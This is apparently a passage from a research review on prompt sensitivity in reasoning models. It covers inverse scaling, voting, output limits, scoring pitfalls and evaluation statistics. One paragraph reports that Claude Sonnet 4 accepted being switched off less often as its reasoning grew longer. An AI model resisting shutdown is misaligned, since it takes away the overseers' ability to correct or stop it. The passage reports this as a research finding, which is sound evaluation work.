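A higher starting accuracy probably can't explain all of the improvement on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4.1 scored 78% there without chain of thought. If chain of thought raised that to 90%, the variance of correctness, m(1 − m), would fall by about half, from 0.17 to 0.09, but instability fell by 70%. Variance and instability need not fall in proportion, but the comparison suggests the reasoning itself made the answers steadier.

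### Which mistakes can a longer chain repair?

The remaining errors suggest why reasoning helps more with random letters than with typos. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation errors that irrelevant text had caused when it answered without reasoning. But it still sometimes solved a different problem than the one asked, or applied the wrong rule. A model can catch a wrong sum by redoing it, but checking its later steps may not reveal that it misunderstood the question.

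A simple calculation shows how much depends on catching mistakes. Suppose a solution takes n steps, each step has a chance e of going wrong, and the model later catches and fixes a mistake with a chance c. If the steps are independent,

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Now suppose that a change of prompt doubles the error rate from 1% to 2% per step.

| | Original prompt | Changed prompt | Drop |
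|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps, no mistakes caught | 74.0% | 54.5% | 19.4 points |
| 30 steps, 80% of mistakes caught | 94.2% | 88.7% | 5.5 points |
| 60 steps, no mistakes caught | 54.7% | 29.8% | 25.0 points |

Extra reasoning makes a model more accurate and less sensitive to the prompt if it goes into checking, but less accurate and more sensitive if it only adds steps. We therefore can't predict from the number of reasoning tokens whether the drop in accuracy when the prompt changes will grow or shrink, and it isn't surprising that studies of different tasks disagree.

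Mistakes in reading the prompt are hard to catch, however long the model reasons. If a typo turns 12 rolls into 21, the model will find 21 every time it rereads the question. This may also explain why extra reasoning helped less with the pictures in Humanity's First Exam and with the flawed problems in SOOHAK. A model that assumes a problem has an answer may spend its extra tokens looking for one. But reasoning did reduce sensitivity to the number ranges that Aarnes and Setty tested, where the prompt still contained everything the model needed.

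Researchers can measure recovery directly by inserting a mistake into a half-finished chain of reasoning and letting the model continue. They need to compare the result with the same chain left alone and with the same chain plus a harmless sentence at that point, because any interruption might disrupt the model's reasoning. They also need to count tokens, because a model may recover its accuracy by starting over. Such a model is robust, but it uses more tokens and could fail if output length is limited.

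Rodionov and colleagues ran a closely related test by adding an extra check to finished reasoning. Gemma 4 31B recovered most of its lost performance only after Shakespeare's plays were removed from the prompt. By then, it had written about 11% more tokens than when it saw the problem alone from the start.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to build tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

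| Task | Size | What could mislead the model |
|---|---|---|
| Count two items, with maths in between | 2,500 questions | One to five statements containing irrelevant numbers, such as probabilities |
| Count two items, with code in between | 2,500 questions | One to five snippets of Python that suggest another way to count |
| Answer a trivial question that resembles a famous paradox | 812 questions | The memory of the real paradox |
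| Predict a student's grade from their habits | 500 students | Habits that sound important but predict little |
| Solve a logic puzzle | 200 puzzles | Many linked clues, some of them irrelevant |

The counting questions begin with a line such as "You have a cat and a dog" and end by asking for a total, which is always 2. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right when the distracting text was mathematical. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. When the distracting text was code, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the mathematical text. With code, its accuracy started lower but rose with its reasoning effort.

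The models' written reasoning shows how they can get a simple question wrong. They mentioned the irrelevant details, raised the obvious answer, and then returned to the details and tried to use them. This habit is sensible on most exam questions, where every number is relevant, but harmful when a question includes irrelevant numbers.

The paradox questions test whether familiar wording causes the same trouble. One describes a room of n people in which there's a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The models' output often mentioned the resemblance to the birthday paradox and began the calculation for it. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. The effect of irrelevant text therefore depends on whether the prompt as a whole points the model towards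 the wrong kind of solution.

The grade predictions use real student data, in which hours of study have a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades, while sleep and stress predict them much less well. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely, so they became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse as their reasoning budgets grew, but Qwen3-32B got better, and several other models showed no clear trend. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades to the prompt made every model more accurate and largely removed the problem. Without those examples, longer reasoning seems to have done harm because it produced more plausible guesses about which habits matter, with no data to test them against.

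#### Where longer reasoning did no harm

Gema and colleagues also tested models on existing benchmarks and found high accuracy at every reasoning length on GSM8K, two other sets of arithmetic problems and GSM-IC. GSM-IC consists of GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added, so distractors do not by themselves cause inverse scaling. The counting tasks add several distractors to a question that needs no reasoning, whereas GSM-IC problems require some reasoning.

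We can set out the counting results as a four-cell comparison if we assume that, without distractors, every model counts a cat and a dog with about 100% accuracy, however much it reasons. With misleading maths in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's accuracy is nearly 100% with no reasoning and 85% to 90% with a lot. The drop caused by the distractors grows from almost nothing to between 10 and 15 points, so on this task more reasoning makes the model more sensitive to the prompt without improving its accuracy on the original prompts.

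But the researchers designed these tasks to produce inverse scaling, and ordinary benchmarks did not show it. The study shows that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs in everyday use. Gema and colleagues note that the synthetic tasks may understate the problem, since real situations are more complicated. The tasks could also overstate it, because people rarely include five statements about probability when asking someone to count two pets.

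The study also includes 15 sets of questions about attitudes that matter for safety, and most showed flat or noisy trends. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers at first but only 47% with longer reasoning. Results on ordinary questions shouldn't be taken as evidence of how well a model resists deliberate attacks on its safeguards, which is a different property.

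### Does the extra length cause the mistakes?

When a long answer is wrong, the model may have made a mistake because it reasoned for too long, or it may have reasoned for longer because it had already made a mistake. Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways, only one of which can distinguish between these explanations.

In the first, which they call controlled overthinking, they specified how much the model should reason. The prompts for Claude and the open models combined a token budget with a phrase such as "don't think", "think harder" or "ultrathink", and OpenAI's models ran at low, medium and high effort. They ran every question three times at each budget. In the second, natural overthinking, the prompts didn't mention length. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy for each rank.

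Ranking the answers to each question by length puts one answer from every question in each rank, so the hard questions are spread evenly. If researchers compared all the long answers with all the short ones, the long group would contain more of the hard questions. But failed attempts at a question may still run longer than successful ones, and the ranking doesn't control for that.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a distractor misleads a model in 30% of its attempts, purely by chance. Those attempts take 2,000 tokens each and always end in a wrong answer, while the others take 500 tokens each.

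| Rank among five answers | When it is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | All five attempts are caught | 99.8% |
| Middle | At least three are caught | 83.7% |
| Longest | At least one is caught | 16.8% |

Reasoning length has no effect on accuracy in this example, although accuracy seems to collapse as reasoning gets longer. A larger reasoning budget would leave the average at 70%, and a smaller one would only cut off answers that would have been wrong anyway.

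DeepSeek-R1's most dramatic result fits this pattern. With five misleading maths statements in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest, but it did not fall this way when the model was asked to reason more. The logic puzzles raise the same doubt. When answers were ranked by length, the longer ones were worse for all three models that the paper shows in detail. When the researchers set the reasoning budget instead, DeepSeek-R1 still declined, but Claude Opus 4 improved, then declined, then recovered, and o3's results were mostly too noisy to show a trend.

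Gema and colleagues take the stronger trend in the ranked answers to mean that models overthink more without a set budget than with one. They also observe that the longest answers contain many attempts to resolve contradictions. A solver runs into contradictions only after making a false deduction, so at least some of these answers were probably long because of an earlier mistake.

Claude Opus 4's results on the counting tasks are the best evidence that length itself does harm, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers assigned the reasoning budget. But putting the word "ultrathink" in front of a trivial question might suggest that the question contains a trick, in which case the instruction changes the prompt as well as the budget. Researchers could avoid special words by cutting the same chain of reasoning off at several points and asking for an answer each time. If the model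 often had the right answer halfway through and the wrong one at the end, the second half of the chain caused the error. The habit of considering the obvious answer and then abandoning it suggests that this happens, but examples alone can't show how often.

All nine models have since been superseded. The effort comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes newer models and shows no inverse scaling. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b all became more accurate at each higher level of effort when the prompt contained irrelevant text. However, this isn't a replication, because random letters don't suggest a wrong method, and reasoning helps with MMLU-Pro questions but not with counting two items.

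#### Misleading passages and tools

The January 2026 tests in *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which compared random text with misleading passages, come closer to the counting tasks. The paper reports that accuracy declined as models used more reasoning tokens in the presence of distractors, and calls this inverse scaling. The cause is again unclear, because distractors that resembled the question more closely led to both longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Length and failure would therefore be linked even if the extra tokens did no harm. Running the same prompts at two assigned effort levels would give a clearer answer.

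Lee and colleagues also found that, in one case, a gain from extra computation disappeared when the prompt changed. They turned reasoning models into agents, which plan in several stages and can call tools such as a search function and a calculator. The agents did better than the same models working alone on clean prompts, but worse when the prompt contained random documents, random chats or misleading passages.

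Their explanation is that agents treat whatever is in the prompt or comes back from a tool as reliable. An error at one stage then becomes part of the plan for the next, and it can also lead the agent to search for more irrelevant material. This resembles the 60-step case above, in which extra steps multiply uncaught mistakes. However, the comparison changes more than the amount of reasoning, since the agents also had tools and different instructions. The result is a reason not to assume that gains measured on clean tasks carry over to agents, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning alone would have had the same result.

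### Can voting make the answers steadier?

The other way to use extra computation is to generate several reasoning chains and take a vote among their answers. When Wang and colleagues tried this with faulty examples in the prompt, voting kept most of its gain over a single chain, but the faulty examples lowered accuracy at least as much with voting as without it.

Voting can either hide or magnify the effect of a changed prompt. Suppose all the wrong chains for a question give the same answer. With enough chains, the vote is then right whenever a single chain has more than a 50% chance of being right. In the next example, a prompt change lowers that chance by 15 percentage points on every question.

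| | Chance of success per chain, original | Chance of success per chain, changed | Single-chain accuracy | Accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of questions | 95%, 85%, 20% | 80%, 70%, 5% | 66.7% → 51.7% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Second set of questions | 95%, 60%, 45% | 80%, 45%, 30% | 66.7% → 51.7% | 66.7% → 33.3% |

A single chain gives the same results on both sets. Voting removes the drop on the first set but more than doubles it on the second, because the success rate on one question there falls below 50%. If the wrong answers differ from one another, as they often do in maths, the right answer can win with a smaller share of the votes. Either way, the effect of voting depends on how many questions have success rates near the threshold for winning, which average accuracy doesn't show. Researchers who study voting should publish the success rate for each question.

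All the chains in an ordinary vote read the same prompt, so a bad wording affects every one of them. A vote across rewordings gives each chain a different version. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with six of ten wordings and 20% of the time with the other four. An ordinary vote that uses one of the four bad wordings will give the wrong answer, however many chains it includes. Across all ten wordings, the chains are right 62% of the time on average, so a vote across them gives the right answer.

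If only four of the ten wordings are good, the average is 48%, and the vote gives everyone the wrong answer, including people whose own wording would have worked. Voting across rewordings makes a model more consistent, but its effect on accuracy depends on how the model does with most wordings.

Voting across rewordings of a prompt also requires rewordings that keep its meaning. These are hardest to produce when the prompt is damaged, as Zhu and colleagues found when they had a small model rewrite misspelled passages. No rewording can restore a number that a typo has replaced with another plausible number. The method is therefore better suited to clean prompts whose phrasing confuses the model than to prompts with missing or altered information.

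Ten chains also use about ten times as many tokens as one, so the fair comparison is with a single chain that uses as many tokens as all ten combined. Sharma and Chopra found that sequential refinement nearly always beat parallel voting when both used the same number of tokens, but they used the benchmarks' original prompts. The ranking could change on altered prompts, because a model producing a single chain sees only one wording and may build on an early misreading, while voting across rewordings gives it several chances to read the question correctly. Researchers could test this by running both methods on the same original and changed prompts with equal numbers of tokens.

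## What can make a robustness result misleading?

A model's score can fall after a change of prompt even if the model reasons as well as before. It may have hit a limit on the length of its answer, refused to answer, or replied in a form the grading software could not read. Small benchmarks and carelessly chosen settings can also create a drop or hide one. Even a well-measured drop may occur on a kind of prompt that people rarely send.

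### Answers that run out of room

Researchers limit the number of tokens in each answer and usually count an answer that reaches the limit as wrong. This affects the four cells unequally, because a model at high effort writes more and so reaches the limit more often, and some changed prompts take extra tokens to decode or interpret.

Suppose a prompt change lowers a model's score by 10 points at low reasoning effort. At high effort, with no limit on output length, the model scores 80% on the original prompts and 74% on the changed ones, so reasoning has reduced the drop to 6 points. Now suppose a length limit cuts off 2% of the high-effort answers on the original prompts and 12% on the changed ones, affecting right and wrong answers at the same rate. If cut-off answers count as wrong, the scores become 78.4% and 65.1%. The drop is now 13.3 points, and reasoning appears to have made the model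 more sensitive to the prompt change.

Golikov and colleagues limited answers on scrambled problems to 32,000 tokens, which had to cover both the decoding and the maths, and counted unfinished answers as failures. That limit may be too low for some models even when there is nothing to decode. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Golikov and colleagues tested the same model.

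The average answer length puts an upper bound on how many answers the token limit could have cut off. Qwen3-30B averaged 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, so at most 41% of its answers could have reached the 32,000-token limit, even if all the others were empty. At least 59% ended on their own, and nearly all of those were wrong, since the model scored about 1%. The limit therefore can't explain most of that collapse. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle, so the limit could have cut off up to 84% of its answers, which makes its score of 0% much weaker evidence about its ability.

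Researchers can fix this by raising the length limit until few answers in any cell reach it, and reporting how many still do. They can then calculate accuracy twice, counting the unfinished answers first as wrong and then as right. Accuracy without a limit should lie between the two figures. Leaving out unfinished answers would bias the result, because the longest answers tend to come from the hardest problems.

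### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument about output limits in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle and made each kind steadily larger. This varied the difficulty rather than the wording, so it did not test prompt sensitivity, but the same scoring problems can affect robustness tests.

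Most of the argument was about two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did better with reasoning than without it on medium-sized puzzles, but failed either way on the largest. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for such tasks.

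*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures on puzzles to the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the models' budget of 64,000. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the models scored zero for failing to find one. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. But a model could pass that test by remembering a textbook program, even if it couldn't carry out the moves itself.

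The objection about River Crossing was correct. In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The length limit explains much less. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi began at 7 or 8 disks. A solution for 8 disks has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. In the corrected text, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models end their answers early. Stopping early would explain incomplete lists of moves, but not wrong moves near the beginning. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called the comment a joke filled with errors.

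A replication supports the same division. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but struggled most with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

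A model's accuracy can also collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger, even if its error rate per move stays the same, because larger puzzles take more moves. For example, a model that makes an uncorrected mistake on 1% of moves would solve 73% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 5 disks, 8% with 8 disks and almost none with 10. Researchers can check whether the error rate changed by recording where the first mistake occurs. In any test that alters a problem, they should also confirm that the new version has a solution and that a full answer fits within the output limit.

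### Refusals and unreadable answers

A single accuracy figure combines several kinds of failure. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers to the original prompts and 100 to the changed ones.

| Outcome | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong | 15 | 16 |
| Refused | 1 | 12 |
| Cut off | 3 | 8 |
| Unreadable | 1 | 4 |

Accuracy falls by 20 points, but the model gives only one more wrong answer. Among the answers that the software could grade, accuracy falls from 84% to 79%. Even this 5-point drop is an imperfect measure of reasoning, because the model may have refused or failed to finish hard problems more often than easy ones.

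Claude Opus 4.6's large drop on scrambled problems came mostly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues' chart uses the same shading for refusals and failed answers, so readers can't count them separately. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers that followed the requested format. This avoids treating formatting errors as reasoning failures, but it also hides any increase in formatting errors as puzzles get larger.

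Some failures come from the company hosting the model rather than the model itself. Several companies can host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some of them returned empty replies, cut answers off early or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. To show how much the choice of host matters, it counted such errors as wrong answers after up to three retries. The open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others, according to a chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. If a host made more errors while a researcher was testing the changed prompts than during the original ones, the drop in score would look like sensitivity to the prompt.

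### Settings that move the score

Even for a simple multiple-choice benchmark, evaluators use different instructions and settings. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and temperature for gpt-oss at high effort, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

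The Decoder reported this range in January 2026 without mentioning that the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with identical settings. The result therefore better illustrates how noisy a 198-question test can be than how much instructions or temperature matter.

Other settings had larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, changing the software that runs the AI agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

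A four-cell comparison could be ruined if the model's host doesn't receive the correct reasoning effort. Epoch AI found this fault with gpt-oss-120b on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct setting, and the model performed the same there at all three effort levels. A researcher who used that host would have measured a reasoning gain of about zero and might have concluded that reasoning doesn't help. Checking that the model uses more reasoning tokens at higher effort would reveal the fault.

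Small models can be especially unstable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature moved their accuracy by up to 15 points. Moving one model between computer clusters changed its score on the 2024 AIME by up to 8 points. Lower temperatures made scores steadier but reduced them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce variance.

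A robustness test should use the same model version, host, temperature and instructions for the original and changed prompts. Sending the two kinds of prompt in random order also helps, because any temporary fault then affects both.

### How much can 60 problems show?

The 2024 and 2025 AIME contain 60 problems in total. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error is

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of problems) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 5.2 points

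A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 70% to 90%. This calculation assumes the 60 problems are a sample from a larger set of similar ones, which is appropriate if the aim is to learn about competition maths in general.

Comparing the same problems before and after a change can be more precise, because an unusually hard problem lowers both scores. With one answer to each version, the standard error of the drop is

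√((share of problems that flip − drop²) / number of problems)

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The uncertainty depends on how many problems flip.

| Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 60 problems, few flips | 6 | 0 | 10 points | 3.9 points |
| Same 60 problems, many flips | 12 | 6 | 10 points | 7.0 points |
| Two unrelated sets of 60 | – | – | 10 points | 7.9 points |

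A drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance if there are few flips, but if there are many, pairing the problems barely helps. Some of those flips may come from random variation between answers, which researchers can reduce by collecting several answers to each version and averaging their scores.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how the choice of analysis affects which differences can be detected on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when one model answers two versions of each problem.

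Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure looks too high. If a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation is at most 9.1 points, when every problem has a 50% chance of success. The 15 points may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Either way, a single run on 30 problems is unreliable, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs.

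Published margins of error may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

A small test can also make a fragile model look robust, because a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To show that a prompt change has little effect, researchers can decide in advance what drop would be negligible, such as 2 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If 10% of problems switch between right and wrong answers, about equally in each direction, a 60-problem test has a margin of error of 8 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 960 problems.

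### Artificial changes and real prompts

Few people type zigzag ciphers or thousands of random letters into a chatbot. *Brittlebench* is motivated by the mistakes real users make, but it uses software to insert mistakes at random. Human errors are probably less evenly spread. For example, someone writing in a second language may repeat the same mistake throughout, and someone in a hurry may leave out the most important word.

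Artificial changes are useful because they can isolate a cause. Golikov and colleagues used ciphers that leave a problem's numbers and logic unchanged, so neither harder arithmetic nor missing information can explain a failure. Failures on real prompts are harder to explain, because a message full of spelling mistakes may also be vaguer than a tidy one, or about a different subject.

But artificial tests don't show how often a problem arises in practice. If each prompt contains at most one kind of change, the total loss of accuracy in everyday use is

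sum over kinds of change of (share of prompts with that change × accuracy drop it causes)

A large drop in accuracy on a robustness test can matter less to the average user than a small one if the prompt change that causes it is rare. Suppose light typos appear in 20% of prompts and lower accuracy on those prompts by 1 point, while ciphers appear in 0.1% and lower it by 50 points. The typos then lower overall accuracy by 0.2 points and the ciphers by 0.05. The larger drop may still reveal more about how the model works.

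Some tests include material from real users. Lee and colleagues used chats between people and AI models as distractors, but the chats were unrelated to the questions. Kelly and colleagues began with model mistakes that people had posted on social media. People tend to post failures that surprise them, so these posts are weak evidence of how often models fail.

A more realistic test could start with messages that contain real errors, collected with the users' permission. People should correct the errors without changing the request, because a language model might also make the question easier. Researchers would then compare the reasoning model's answers to the two versions. This test would work only for messages whose answers can be checked, which may not be typical of what people ask.

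### A worked test plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether light typos reduce a model's reasoning gain on maths problems. A test could go as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 problems. Use a pilot run to remove those the model always or never solves, then discard the pilot answers.
2. Use software to misspell 5% of the words, leaving every number intact, and have people check a random sample to confirm that the correct answers still hold.
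3. Set the same output limit for all four cells, high enough that very few answers reach it.
4. Collect eight answers to each version at low effort and eight at high effort, or 32,000 in all, with the prompts in random order.
5. Record the outcome of each answer (correct, wrong, refused, cut off or unreadable) and the number of tokens it used.
6. Calculate the drop for each problem, then resample whole problems to obtain confidence intervals.

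The researcher should also check that the method doesn't find a drop where none exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, the researcher could compare four of the answers to each original prompt with the other four.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

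| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original prompts | 62% | 81% |
| Accuracy with typos | 55% | 77% |
| Accuracy drop | 7 points | 4 points |
| Right to wrong | 15% | 9% |
| Wrong to right | 8% | 5% |
| Flips in each direction between two original runs | 7% | 4% |
| Cut off, original → typos | 0% → 0% | 0.3% → 0.9% |
| Average tokens, original → typos | 750 → 780 | 6,000 → 6,600 |

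The reasoning gain survives typos, at 22 points compared with 19 on the original prompts. Counting all unfinished answers as correct would make little difference, changing the drop at high effort from 4 points to 3.4.

Only part of the instability comes from the typos. At high effort, 9% of results go from right to wrong when typos are added, but 4% would do so if the model answered the original prompt again. The typos therefore add about 5 points of right-to-wrong changes and 1 point of wrong-to-right changes, for a net drop in accuracy of 4 points.

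The drop is 3 points smaller at high effort, mostly because accuracy starts closer to 100%. If the typos cut the odds of a correct answer by the same proportion at both levels, the drop at high effort would be 4.8 points. The remaining 0.8-point difference could be due to chance.

High effort also uses about eight times as many tokens as low effort. The researcher can compare the two settings at a similar number of tokens by taking a vote among the eight low-effort answers to each prompt. Matching the token counts can change the size of the gain considerably. Shojaee and colleagues gave models with and without extended reasoning the same token budget and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models kept an advantage on the AIME.

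Suppose the vote scores 70% on the original prompts and 64% with typos. Compared with this vote, which uses a similar amount of compute, longer reasoning gains 11 points on the original prompts and 13 with typos, instead of 19 and 22. Testing another kind of change, such as rewording, would take only 16,000 more answers if the model and settings stayed the same, because the researcher could reuse the answers to the original prompts.
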